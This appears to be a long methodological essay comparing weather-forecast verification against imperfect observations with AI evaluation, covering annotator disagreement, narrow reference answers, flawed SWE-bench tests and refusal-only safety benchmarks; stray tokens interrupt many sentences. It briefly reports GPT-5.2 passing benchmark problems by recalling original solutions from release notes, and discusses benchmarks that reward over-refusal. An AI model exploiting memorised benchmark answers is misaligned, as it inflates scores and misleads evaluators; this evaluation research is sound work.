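About a quarter of the disagreements here (26%) came from misreading or missing knowledge, which a careful check can correct. Nearly as many came from different expectations. Those have a true answer, but finding it would take research. Only the 21% that came from different weights are plainly about values, and no experiment would resolve them.

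### Noise or a difference in standards

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise want to average it away. Many conflicting labels are plainly mistakes, like those of the DICES annotators who judged the user instead of the chatbot, and there is no benefit in preserving them as a point of view. Independent mistakes tend to cancel when enough people vote. A developer also has to decide whether to release a model, and a company with a written policy can appoint someone to interpret it. The stable rankings in *Whose Gold?* suggest that for some purposes the remaining disagreement hardly matters.

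The opposing approach, perspectivism, keeps each annotator's label and treats disagreement as information. Jha cites Xu and Jurgens (2026) as recent defenders of this view. Oesterling and colleagues cite Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), who argue that majority votes suppress minority views and can make models worse. The main argument is that hiring more annotators from a pool that mostly shares one standard makes the majority label more stable but no more correct. The majority in a different pool might choose the opposite label, so whoever hires the annotators decides whose standards count.

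One objection to keeping every vote is that it also keeps annotators' mistakes, and that a difference between small demographic groups may be chance. Perspectivists can accept this and still want to correct the mistakes first, as Oesterling and colleagues propose. Another objection is that if 40% of annotators call a response unsafe, the developer still has to allow it or block it. The developer does need a threshold, but a majority vote sets it at 50% without anyone having to justify that choice. For a harm that falls mainly on a minority, such as advice that is dangerous only to people with a particular illness, a developer might reasonably block a response when 20% object.

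How much a majority label discards depends on how much disagreement remains once annotators have corrected their slips and understood the instructions. In the DiagSafe study, three experts were unanimous on 98% of responses before any discussion, so a majority label discards almost nothing. In TASTE, discussion on its own didn't bring researchers closer to colleagues outside the conversation. Agreement with them was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards, and rose to 68% only among the judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Averaging two researchers' scores without a discussion didn't help either, although that result is weak because it rests on only 44 comparisons. Discussion should have raised agreement if the disagreements had been mostly slips.

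The noise view therefore seems right for tests of clear violations of a written policy, where the remedy is better instructions and a second look. It is much less convincing for preferences and borderline advice, where a single label hides real disagreement. Evaluators often can't tell from a dataset which situation applies. When Jha looked for other preference datasets to study, he found that each conversation in PRISM was rated by only one person, and that HelpSteer2 contained combined scores without rater identities. Publishing only a majority label also loses information, because evaluators can't recover the individual labels from it.

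## How weather forecasters score against imperfect observations

Weather forecasters have imperfect references too, and since the 1990s they have worked out several ways to allow for the errors.

### Forecasts, observations and ensembles

Meteorologists call the checking of forecasts verification and each instrument reading an observation. Instruments cover only part of the atmosphere, so weather centres also compute an analysis, a complete estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment. A computer combines the latest observations with a short forecast from an earlier run, which helps fill in areas without instruments. The next forecast starts from this analysis, and meteorologists can later use the analysis as the reference for verifying older forecasts.

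An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. If 30% of the members fall below freezing, the forecast probability of frost is 30%. The standard deviation of the members, called the spread, indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

A single day can't show whether a 30% forecast of frost was right. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, therefore judge a forecasting system by two properties over many days. It is reliable if frost occurs on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. It has resolution if its forecasts separate days with different risks. A system that forecasts the long-term average frequency of frost every day is perfectly reliable but useless, because it has no resolution.

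The rank histogram is a common check of an ensemble's reliability. The evaluator sorts the ensemble members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. With 51 members there are 52 possible positions, each equally likely in an ideal ensemble, so the observation should fall outside the whole ensemble 2 times in 52, or 3.8% of the time. If it falls outside much more often, the histogram is U-shaped, and evaluators usually conclude that the spread is too small.

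### Where observation errors come from

Observation error, the difference between an observation and the truth, has two parts. Measurement error comes from the instrument. Representativeness error arises because a thermometer measures one spot, while the forecast describes the average over a grid square many kilometres wide. Mittermaier (2015) gives the instrument error for temperature as about 0.1 K and notes that the site's location and altitude may matter much more. A thermometer on a valley floor can be accurate to 0.1 K and still read 2 K below the average for its square. Ben Bouallegue (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Forecasts*, treats representativeness as the main source of observation uncertainty near the ground.

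In *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, Bowler (2007) writes that observation errors are difficult to estimate. One way is to compare pairs of stations at various distances and work out how much two stations would still differ if they stood side by side. Real differences in the weather disappear at zero distance, so any remaining difference must be error. For wind speeds measured by weather balloons about 1.5 km above the ground, Bowler used an error of 1.6 metres per second.

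Ignoring these errors became harder to justify as forecasts improved. *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability* (Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues, 2002) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) could by then forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals one day ahead about as accurately as a balloon could measure it. Forecasts are commonly tested on this height.

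### Why an ideal ensemble looks overconfident

Take an ideal ensemble with a spread of 1.0 K and so many members that chance barely affects its mean, m. In an ideal ensemble the true temperature, t, behaves like one more member, so it typically differs from m by 1.0 K as well. The thermometer reads y = t + ε, where ε is the observation error. The measured forecast error is then

y − m = (t − m) + ε

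Squaring both sides and averaging over many days gives

average of (y − m)² = average of (t − m)² + average of ε² + 2 × average of (t − m)ε

The last term is zero if the observation errors average zero and are independent of the forecast errors. If the observation error is also 1.0 K, the right-hand side is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, and the measured error is √2, or about 1.41 K. The spread is still 1.0 K, so the ratio of spread to error is 0.71. This ensemble is ideal, even though a ratio below 1 normally means an ensemble is overconfident.

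The distortion grows as forecasts improve. Each row below shows an ideal ensemble scored against observations with an error of 1.0 K:

| Spread and true error | Measured error | Spread divided by measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 K | 3.16 K | 0.95 |
| 1.0 K | 1.41 K | 0.71 |
| 0.5 K | 1.12 K | 0.45 |

Safety tests have a similar problem, since false alarms distort the measured failure rate most when a model rarely fails.

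The rank histogram is misleading too. If the observation errors follow a bell curve, about 13% of observations fall outside an ideal 51-member ensemble with a spread of 1.0 K, instead of the 3.8% expected without errors. A forecaster who overlooked the errors might widen the spread to 1.41 K, which would make the ensemble match the observations perfectly but leave it too uncertain about the truth.

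If the evaluator only wants the typical size of the forecast error, subtraction is enough. Bowler subtracts the squared observation error from the squared measured error and takes the square root. With a measured wind error of 3.0 metres per second and an observation error of 1.6, the estimated true error is √(9.00 − 2.56), or about 2.5. The result depends heavily on the assumed observation error when the forecast and observation errors are similar in size. In the temperature example, an evaluator who assumed an observation error of 1.2 K instead of 1.0 K would get a forecast error of 0.75 K instead of 1.0 K. Subtraction adjusts only the average error, so it can't correct a rank histogram or a score for a stated probability.

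### Adding observation error to the forecast

The perturbed-ensemble method, which goes back to Anderson's 1996 work, makes the forecast as noisy as the observation before comparing them. The evaluator adds to each member a random error drawn from the assumed distribution of observation errors. Three members at 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 K might receive errors of +0.7, −1.2 and +0.3 K and become 1.7, 0.8 and 3.3 K. In a large ensemble with a spread of 1.0 K, adding errors of 1.0 K raises the spread to 1.41 K, which equals the measured error, so the ratio returns to 1.

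Leutbecher explains in *Ensemble Verification II* (2024) that the method works because the observation is the truth plus an error. If the truth behaves like a member of the ensemble, the observation must behave like a member plus an error. The method requires the evaluator to know the distribution of observation errors, and the errors must be independent of the forecast.

Saetra and colleagues tested the method on a simple chaotic system of three equations, where they knew the truth exactly. Each experiment had 60,000 forecasts from a 51-member ensemble. They varied the ensemble's initial spread and chose whether to add noise to the observations, to the members, or to both. These are six of their twelve experiments:

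| Initial spread | Noise in observations | Noise added to members | Rank histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | No | Flat |
| Correct | Yes | No | U-shaped |
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Flat |
| Too small | No | No | U-shaped |
| Too small | Yes | Yes | U-shaped |
| Too large | Yes | Yes | Bell-shaped |

Without the correction, an ideal ensemble checked against noisy observations looked almost the same as an overconfident one checked against perfect observations. The correction removed this false sign of overconfidence but left the real faults visible. Observation errors had much less effect on another check, the reliability diagram, which plots how often an event occurred against its forecast probability.

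Saetra and colleagues then applied the method to ECMWF's forecasts of ocean waves, scored against measurements from buoys and platforms. Three days ahead, more than 25% of the observed wave heights fell outside the ensemble. They assumed that buoy errors were about 12% of the wave height. When they added errors of that size to the ensemble members, less than 10% of the observations fell outside. That is still well above the 3.8% expected from a reliable ensemble, so the ensemble was probably too narrow, but by much less than it had seemed.

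Before the correction, the wave forecasts looked most overconfident three days ahead, and the share of observations outside the ensemble's range dropped to about 15% by day ten. After the correction, the share was roughly the same at every forecast range. Observation error explains the earlier pattern well, because it matters most when forecast errors are small, as they are at short range.

A second test supports the same conclusion without relying on the correction. When Saetra and colleagues scored the 500-hectopascal forecasts against analyses, up to 10–12% of the values fell outside the ensemble in most regions, but only 7% did in Europe, where a dense observing network makes the analysis more accurate.

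The perturbed-ensemble method can't correct a bad estimate of the observation error. Suppose the true observation error is 0.5 K and the evaluator assumes 1.0 K. An ensemble with a spread of 1.0 K and a true error of 1.32 K is overconfident. Yet its measured error is √(1.32² + 0.5²), or 1.41 K, and its perturbed spread is also 1.41 K, so its spread looks correct.

Adding noise also hides some of the difference between a precise forecast and a vague one. It increases the spreads of two ideal ensembles from 0.5 K and 1.0 K to 1.12 K and 1.41 K, so the better ensemble's spread is 21% smaller instead of 50% smaller. In simulations, *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems* (Candille and Talagrand, 2008) found that the method recovered the system's real reliability but understated its resolution. Talagrand and colleagues object that the method measures how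 well a forecast predicts the observations rather than reality.

Bowler similarly argues that adding noise to the members treats observation error as if it were a fault in the forecast. That can be reasonable for representativeness error, since a forecast for a whole grid square needs some extra uncertainty before it applies to one thermometer. It makes less sense for a faulty thermometer. Bowler's alternative, deconvolution, leaves the forecast unchanged and estimates the distribution of true values from the distribution of observations. If observations vary by 1.41 K around a given forecast and their errors are 1.0 K, the true values vary by 1.0 K. Recovering the full shape of the distribution takes many more observations, and Talagrand and colleagues weren't sure evaluators would have enough.

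### Turning the observation into a probability

Candille and Talagrand proposed the observational-probability method, which changes the observation instead of the forecast. It replaces each observation with a probability distribution that reflects the likely error. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome in the Brier score is then a probability instead of 0 or 1.

Suppose a thermometer reads 0.5 K above freezing, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0 K. A bell curve of that width centred on the reading gives a 69% probability that the temperature is above freezing, so the recorded outcome is 0.69. A forecast of 69% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and a forecast of 100% gets (1 − 0.69)², or about 0.10.

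If the true temperature is 0.5 K above freezing, the forecaster who said 100% was right but still gets the worse score. Other readings don't cancel this out, because the recorded outcome averages 0.64 over all the readings this thermometer could give at that temperature. A forecast of 64% therefore has the best expected score. Talagrand and colleagues warn that this effect can lower a forecast's measured performance once its error becomes smaller than the observation error.

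This happens because the method counts the observation error twice. The reading already contains one error, and spreading a distribution around it adds another. In the earlier temperature example, the ensemble with the best expected score would have a spread of √(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.73 K. That is further from the correct 1.0 K than the 1.41 K favoured by scoring against raw observations.

Candille and Talagrand's simulations fit this explanation. Their method made reliability look worse and resolution look better than ignoring observation error did, and tests on the Canadian weather service's ensemble confirmed both effects. The method also can't produce a rank histogram, because it represents each observation as a distribution, which has no single position among the ensemble members.

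*Observational probability method to assess ensemble precipitation forecasts* (Santos and Ghelli, 2011) applied the idea to rain, taking the distribution from the amounts observed within each grid square. For example, if 3 of 10 gauges in a square recorded more than 5 millimetres, the outcome for "more than 5 millimetres" would be 0.3. Resolution again improved and reliability became much worse, especially for light rain.

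A proportion like 0.3 is the truth, or a good estimate of it, if the forecaster is trying to predict what share of the square gets heavy rain. A vote share is too, if the evaluator wants to know how many doctors consider a response safe. The method goes wrong when there is a single true answer and the distribution only describes the evaluator's doubt about it.

### Scoring against several references

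An evaluator can score the forecasts against several references and see whether the conclusions change. This doesn't require modelling or estimating the observation error, but it helps only if the references have different errors.

Analyses are convenient references because they cover every grid square and have the same scale as the forecast, which avoids much of the representativeness error. But an analysis relies partly on an earlier forecast from the same model, so its errors tend to resemble the errors of the forecasts it is used to score. This is a dependent error. If ρ is the correlation between the two, then

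measured error² = forecast error² + analysis error² − 2ρ × forecast error × analysis error

For wind speed, Bowler estimated an analysis error of 0.6 metres per second. The estimated correlation between analysis and forecast errors was 0.83 for 12-hour forecasts, falling to 0.33 at 72 hours. Suppose two weather centres make equally good 12-hour forecasts, with a true error of 1.0 metre per second, and each centre's analysis has these error properties for its own forecasts but is unrelated to the other centre's errors. Each centre would then have a measured error of 0.60 against its own analysis and 1.17 against the other's. Each would appear clearly better when its own analysis was used to score both, and Leutbecher warns against comparing centres in this way.

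Using both references would expose the problem, since each produces a different winner. Ramon gives a similar warning about seasonal forecasts, where arbitrarily choosing between a reanalysis and point observations can lead to error. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather using one fixed version of a model.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares AI and conventional forecasts against two references, HRES-fc0, which is the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, and the reanalysis ERA5. The researchers scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0 while assuming that ERA5 was the truth, then did the reverse, each time correcting the scores for the reference's assumed error. They consider HRES-fc0 more likely to be accurate because it is more detailed and agrees with weather stations, but they tested both assumptions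 in case they are wrong.

They had to try both assumptions because the disagreement between two references doesn't show which one is at fault. If two temperature datasets typically differ by 1.0 K, each could have an independent error of 0.71 K, or one could be perfect and the other off by 1.0 K. A third reference would settle this if all three had independent errors. Writing d12, d13 and d23 for the typical differences between the pairs, the squared error of the first reference is

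(d12² + d13² − d23²) / 2

If the squared differences between three references are 1.00, 1.25 and 0.75, their squared errors are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50. But analyses often use the same satellites and stations, and any error they share, such as all three being 0.5 K too warm, disappears from the differences.

### Ferro's two criticisms

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, argues that when observations contain errors, ordinary proper scores can favour a forecaster whose forecasts of the truth are worse. The scores also change with the quality of the observations, which can hide real changes in the forecasts. Ferro considers the existing remedies unsatisfactory.

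A hypothetical tornado example shows which fault affects which method. On a certain kind of day, a tornado forms half the time. One forecaster correctly says 50% and another says 30%. Observers never report a tornado that didn't happen, so r0 is 0, but they miss 40% of real ones, so r1 is 40%. The chance of a recorded tornado is therefore 30%. Later the observers improve and miss 10%, which raises the chance of a recorded tornado to 45%.

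For the perturbed-ensemble method, the evaluator reduces each forecast by the share of tornadoes that observers miss, so 50% becomes 30% at first and 45% later. For the observational-probability method, a day without a report counts as the probability that a tornado formed unseen. The evaluator calculates this from the fact that tornadoes form on 5% of all days, and gets 2% at first and 0.5% later. These are the expected Brier scores, where lower is better:

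| Method | Share of tornadoes missed | Forecaster who says 50% | Forecaster who says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against the truth | None | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Ignoring the errors | 40% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Ignoring the errors | 10% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Perturbed ensemble | 40% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perturbed ensemble | 10% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Observational probability | 40% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Observational probability | 10% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

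When observers miss 40% of tornadoes, ignoring those errors ranks the worse forecaster higher. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the international working group JWGFVR, suggests that even skewed observations can give a good idea of which forecast is better. This is often true, but the tornado case is an exception.

The perturbed-ensemble method ranks the two forecasters correctly in both periods. However, the better forecaster's score still worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, although only the observers have changed. Someone tracking these scores over the years would wrongly conclude that the forecasts had deteriorated.

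The observational-probability method has both faults in this example. The evaluator could correct the ranking by using the true 50% chance for these days instead of the general 5%, but that chance is what the forecasters are trying to predict. An evaluator who already knew it would hardly need the observations.

Scoring forecasts against two sets of observations doesn't correct the errors in either. If one network missed 40% of tornadoes and another missed 10%, a different forecaster would score best against each. The evaluator would learn that the ranking depends on the observations, but would need to know the networks' error rates to decide which ranking to trust.

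The remaining fault of the perturbed-ensemble method matters more for some purposes than for others. Ben Bouallegue (2018), in *On the impact of observation uncertainty on ensemble verification results*, stresses that the ranking of competing systems shouldn't depend on the quality of the observations, and in the 2020 work he presents the method as a generic recommendation, citing Ferro. The method may well be good enough for choosing between two forecasts scored on the same observations. It is unsuitable for tracking progress while the observations change, or for checking a score against a fixed limit, because those uses need a score whose average equals the score against the truth. Bowler's subtraction already provides this for squared errors, and Ferro's corrected scores do so for probability forecasts.

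## When the reference does not represent what is being judged

Most of the forecasters' methods need an estimate of the observation error, and much of that error has nothing to do with the quality of the instrument. ECMWF tells users to read its forecast values as averages over a grid box, not as the weather at the exact grid point. The gap between a station's reading and such an average has two parts:

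reading − area average = (reading − value at the site) + (value at the site − area average)

The first bracket is the measurement error, and the second is the representativeness error.

This mismatch can be large for rain. In an example from *Could a perfect model ever satisfy the forecaster?* (Zsoter, Göber and Richardson, 2007), nine gauges in a square about 80 km wide recorded between 2.1 and 8.2 mm, with an average of 3.8 mm. A forecast of 3.8 mm would be exactly right for the square but 4.4 mm too low at the wettest gauge. In the paper's thought experiment, a "perfect model" always forecasts the true average of the gauges. Zsoter and colleagues tested whether it could predict that at least one gauge in the square would exceed 50 mm in a day. On a skill score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it reached only about 0.5 in winter, and even that required treating any average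 above about 30 mm as a forecast of the event.

### Measuring how far a point differs from its area

In a 2020 memorandum for ECMWF, Ben Bouallegue estimated how temperature, wind and rain at single points vary around the area average. European weather services supplied readings from a network 2 to 10 times as dense as the standard one. Ben Bouallegue took square areas with at least five stations, estimated each area's average from its stations' readings, and paired each reading with that average. Four months of pairs were used to fit a formula for the distribution of point values given the area average, and four other months were used to test it.

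The three quantities needed different distributions:

- Temperatures follow a bell curve around the area value, adjusted by 6.5 K per kilometre for the station's height. The curve widens as the station's height departs from the height of the ground in the weather model.
- Wind speeds follow a bell curve cut off at zero, and the curve is wider when the average wind is stronger.
- Rain follows a skewed distribution with a long tail, shifted so that some points can stay dry while others get wet.

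The spreads in the table were calculated from the published parameters for squares 18 km wide, the ensemble's grid spacing at the time. Ben Bouallegue used the perturbed-ensemble method to account for these spreads and rescored the forecasts for summer 2018 with a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

| Quantity | Spread of point values | Score improvement one day ahead | Score improvement further ahead |
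|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.4 K with no height difference, 1.35 K with a difference of 100 m | 11% | Still noticeable at day 15 |
| Wind speed | 1.5 m/s around an average of 4 m/s | 15% | 6% at day 7 |
| Daily rain | 6 mm around an average of 10 mm | 12% | Under 2% after day 7 |

The correction did not change the underlying forecasts. Before it, next-day wind forecasts scored about the same as 15-day forecasts, which is hardly believable. Afterwards, the error grew with the forecast range for about a week and then levelled off, as it should.

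The correction also made the forecasts look more reliable. In summer, the five-day forecast probabilities of temperatures above about 20 °C looked almost reliable. In winter the temperature ensemble still looked too narrow, and the probabilities of heavy rain were still unreliable, so those faults probably lie in the forecasts themselves. The fitted spreads are approximate, though. For wind, they are too large in summer and too small in winter because the formula ignores the season.

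### A reference answer as a single station

A correct reference answer can misrepresent the range of good replies in the same way. Suppose the sleeping-tablet question has three equally good replies: keep to the prescribed dose, call a pharmacist, or get up and read until you feel sleepy. The reference is the pharmacist reply, and the grader accepts only responses that match it. A model that gives each reply a third of the time scores 33%, even though all its replies are good.

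As with other label errors, a larger test doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 questions of this kind, the faultless model would still score between 32% and 34%.

Some weather stations are warmer than their grid squares and others are colder, so the errors partly cancel over many stations. The errors from a reference that is too narrow don't cancel, because they all make good replies count as bad.

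The error also favours some models over others. Let g be the share of a model's replies that are good, and h the share of those good replies that match the reference. If bad replies never match, then

score = g × h

The faultless model gives only good replies (g = 1), and a third of them mention a pharmacist (h = 1/3), so it scores 33%. Suppose another model gives bad advice 40% of the time, but learned from the same material as the reference, so 90% of its good replies mention a pharmacist. It scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, which is 21 points higher. If 1 means a good reply, the miss rate r1 is 1 − h, which is 67% for the faultless model and 10% for the other. The error is dependent because its rate varies with the model being judged, and it raises the scores of models that resemble the reference.

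### Software tests that reject correct solutions

Software gives the clearest measurements of this error, because engineers can check whether a rejected program works. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes hidden tests. The tests come from the change that human programmers originally made, so they can depend on details of that solution.

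OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
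| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but only one is in the description.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. But those 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

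The audit also found that one model benefited from knowing the original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. In the formula, it had a higher h than a model that had never seen the solutions, but this difference doesn't measure programming skill.

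OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found that 200 of the 731 tasks were broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

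Some of those faults raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, although OpenAI estimated that only 70% of the tasks were sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

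METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review solutions that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR assumed that the maintainers would also reject every solution that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit makes this assumption doubtful for the harder problems, though a solution can work and still not meet a maintainer's standards.

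### Safety tests that accept only a refusal

A safety test is similarly narrow if it accepts only refusals. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, running each request three times. A keyword search found an explicit refusal in 46.0% of the responses, while LLM judges considered only 2.7% harmful. A test that accepted only explicit refusals would fail the other 54%, 20 times the share that the judges found harmful.

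At least 51% of the responses were neither explicit refusals nor harmful in the judges' view, and nobody classified them further. They may include sound, cautious answers, failed attempts to help with the request, and refusals that the keyword search missed because of their unusual wording.

HarmBench counts whether a model complied or refused. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. They counted a response as a pass only if two LLM judges both gave it full marks, so a partly cautious answer failed just as full compliance did. Three separate tendencies to refuse, one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario and one for requests for copyrighted text, predicted the results better than a single tendency did. Copyright items make up a quarter of the total, so a model that refused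 every dangerous request but reproduced every copyrighted text would score only about 75%. The score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles dangerous requests.

Some tests even score one form of refusal above another. The rubric in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) gives 5 points for a sensitive refusal that offers an alternative, 3 for a brief or abrupt refusal and 1 for doing what the user asked. A model that fulfils 40% of the inappropriate requests and refuses the rest sensitively and with an alternative averages 3.4, while one that refuses them all curtly averages only 3.0. The average is therefore misleading as a measure of safety, though the rubric may be a fair measure of politeness.

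Partial answers can decide which safety method looks better. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compared its own method with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless prompts that look dangerous:

| Response | UpSafe°C | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Partial refusal | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Full refusal | 30.1% | 39.9% |

If partial refusals count as refusals, the two methods refuse at almost the same rate, 39.8% and 40.9%. If they count as answers, UpSafe°C refuses about 10 percentage points less often. Many partial refusals probably had some substance, since their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals. But the paper rightly warns that length alone doesn't make a response useful.

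Evaluators don't agree on how to count such responses. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a safe partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success on the FalseReject benchmark, but counts a partial refusal as an error on XSTest. A cautious reply to the sleeping-tablet question could fit both descriptions.

Maple and colleagues handle partial answers better by scoring each response from 0 to 2 on two scales: how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and how much it helps someone carry out that behaviour. A clear refusal gets 0 on both. For most kinds of harm, only a 2 counts as a violation, so a neutral answer with general background can still pass. The scales describe a response more fully than the final verdict does, but they are less reliable. Nine reviewers of 40 responses agreed well on the verdict, with a reliability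 of 0.88, but less well on the two scales, at 0.54 and 0.63.

The same standard has a much cruder rule for medical, legal and financial advice, which the jailbreak benchmark leaves out. To answer such questions in full, a model only has to add a disclaimer saying it is not a professional and may make mistakes. Read literally, the rule would pass a bare yes to the sleeping-tablet question if the disclaimer followed, and would fail the careful response A without one.

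A narrow reference can also make a model look safer than it is. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge receives one expected unsafe answer and checks whether the response conveys that answer's specific content. The judge might therefore miss a response that describes a different dangerous procedure.

### Value questions with one correct answer

A single reference is even harder to defend when the question is about values. In each question, *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a statement and an opposing one, then calculates a "correct rate" from how often the model sides with the expected statement. Suppose 60% of a country's people agree with a statement. A model that always agrees scores 100%, while a model that agrees 60% of the time, as the population does, scores 60%.

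*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution in the World Values Survey. A model that agrees 60% of the time would match perfectly if 60% of respondents agreed. The evaluator still has to choose a population, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a country is a poor proxy for a culture.

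A survey is also the wrong reference for some questions about morality. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the values people hold from the principles used to reach a judgement from those values. Two people can care equally about harm and still disagree about a case, because one adds up the harm to everyone and the other refuses to use a person as a means. A model that matches the survey may not be able to apply either principle. Testing that would require a record of what each moral theory implies in particular cases, and Kierans and colleagues find no shared record. Each benchmark uses its own, so a model may do well on one version of a theory and badly on another.

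### Ways to widen the reference

The simplest remedy is a more flexible grader. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) explains that many evaluators now give the reference to an LLM judge because methods that compare wording work badly on long and varied answers. A judge can recognise the same advice in other words, but it may still mark down different advice that is just as good, because it is instructed to compare the answer with the reference.

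Removing the reference creates other problems. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges rated responses one at a time without a reference, ten times each. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating, and the judges were generous because most responses look good in isolation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that reference answers make judges more accurate. A narrow reference may therefore be better than none, provided the judge is told that other answers can be acceptable.

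Using several references helps when a question has few good answers. In the sleeping-tablet example, a second reference would raise the faultless model's score from 33% to 67%, and a third to 100%. If a question had 20 equally good answers, three references would cover only 15% of them.

A rubric can cover many more answers than an example can, because it describes what a good answer must do. The prompt-specific rubrics in DiagSafe brought judges into closer agreement with experts, but a rubric can also be too narrow. *MoReBench* (2025) scored moral reasoning with more than 23,000 human-written criteria for 1,000 scenarios and reported serious shortcomings in leading models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark and found that part of the poor result depended on how the criteria were worded and what they covered. Even with about 23 criteria per scenario, the benchmark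 evidently missed some good reasoning. Kierans and colleagues add that the benchmark's adjustment for length can reward short answers that satisfy the criteria without showing much reasoning.

The closest equivalent to Ben Bouallegue's method is to estimate the whole range of acceptable answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the set of all reasonable answers to a question its Overton window, and suggests finding it by surveying people and grouping similar replies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have since built a score on this idea and run a study with 1,208 participants, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). A related benchmark, OP-Bench, has 60 questions with people's written opinions sorted into groups. A judge estimates how well one response represents the people in each group, according to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large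 Language Models* (2026).

Unlike a safety test, this score rewards a response for covering many views at once, so a model that gave one sound answer would score badly. A safety evaluator could still reuse the groups by accepting any response that belonged to a group whose advice experts considered safe, though these studies did not test this approach.

### Where the comparison with weather stations fails

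Ben Bouallegue could use stations that weather services were already running. Meteorologists have also built denser networks for research, such as one in England, described by Göber, with 49 rain gauges in 135 square kilometres. There is no comparable supply of good answers to safety questions unless someone collects it, and such collections are still small. OP-Bench, for example, has 60 questions.

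The weather formulas also transfer from place to place. Once Ben Bouallegue had fitted the temperature formula, it could be used to estimate the error anywhere in Europe from just the size of a grid square and the height of a station. No known formula predicts how many good answers a prompt has, so collecting 50 answers about sleeping tablets would reveal little about a question on tax law.

Another difference is that averaging more stations in a square brings the estimate closer to the true area average, but collecting more answers doesn't show which are right. If most people would tell the person to take the second tablet, a survey would put bad advice at the centre of the range. For questions with a factual answer, experts have to check the collected answers before anyone uses them as references.

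An evaluator who only wants to know how far the reference distorts a score can do less work by having experts read a sample of the responses that the test rejected. Suppose a model scores 33%, and experts find that 45 of 50 rejected responses were good. If the responses that passed were all good, the model's true rate of good answers is about 33% + 0.9 × 67%, or 93%. The evaluator has to repeat this check for every model, because models may differ in how closely their good answers resemble the reference.

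## Scores corrected for observation error

Evaluators can correct a pass rate by having experts read a sample of rejected responses. A score for stated probabilities needs further correction, because wrong labels also change which probability earns the best score.

### How a proper score misleads

Suppose hail falls at an airport on 1% of days. The observers there make the same errors as the safety judge in earlier examples, with an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10%, so they record hail on 2.88% of days. The expected Brier score for a forecast f against their records is

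(f − 0.0288)² + 0.0288 × 0.9712

which is lowest when f is 2.88%. A forecaster who correctly says 1% every day scores worse than one who says 2.88%, and no better than one who says 4.76%, nearly five times the true probability. The score is still proper, but it is proper for what the observers will write down.

### Corrections before Ferro

Meteorologists had tried to allow for misrecorded events before Ferro's 2017 paper. In *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert (2005) adjusted a skill score for yes-or-no forecasts, citing tornado spotting and pilots' reports of icing as observations that are often wrong. Their method estimates the errors from expert opinion or from a sample of better data. In 2006, Bowler published a correction for scores based on counts of hits, misses and false alarms. It estimates the distribution of true values from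 the distribution of observed ones.

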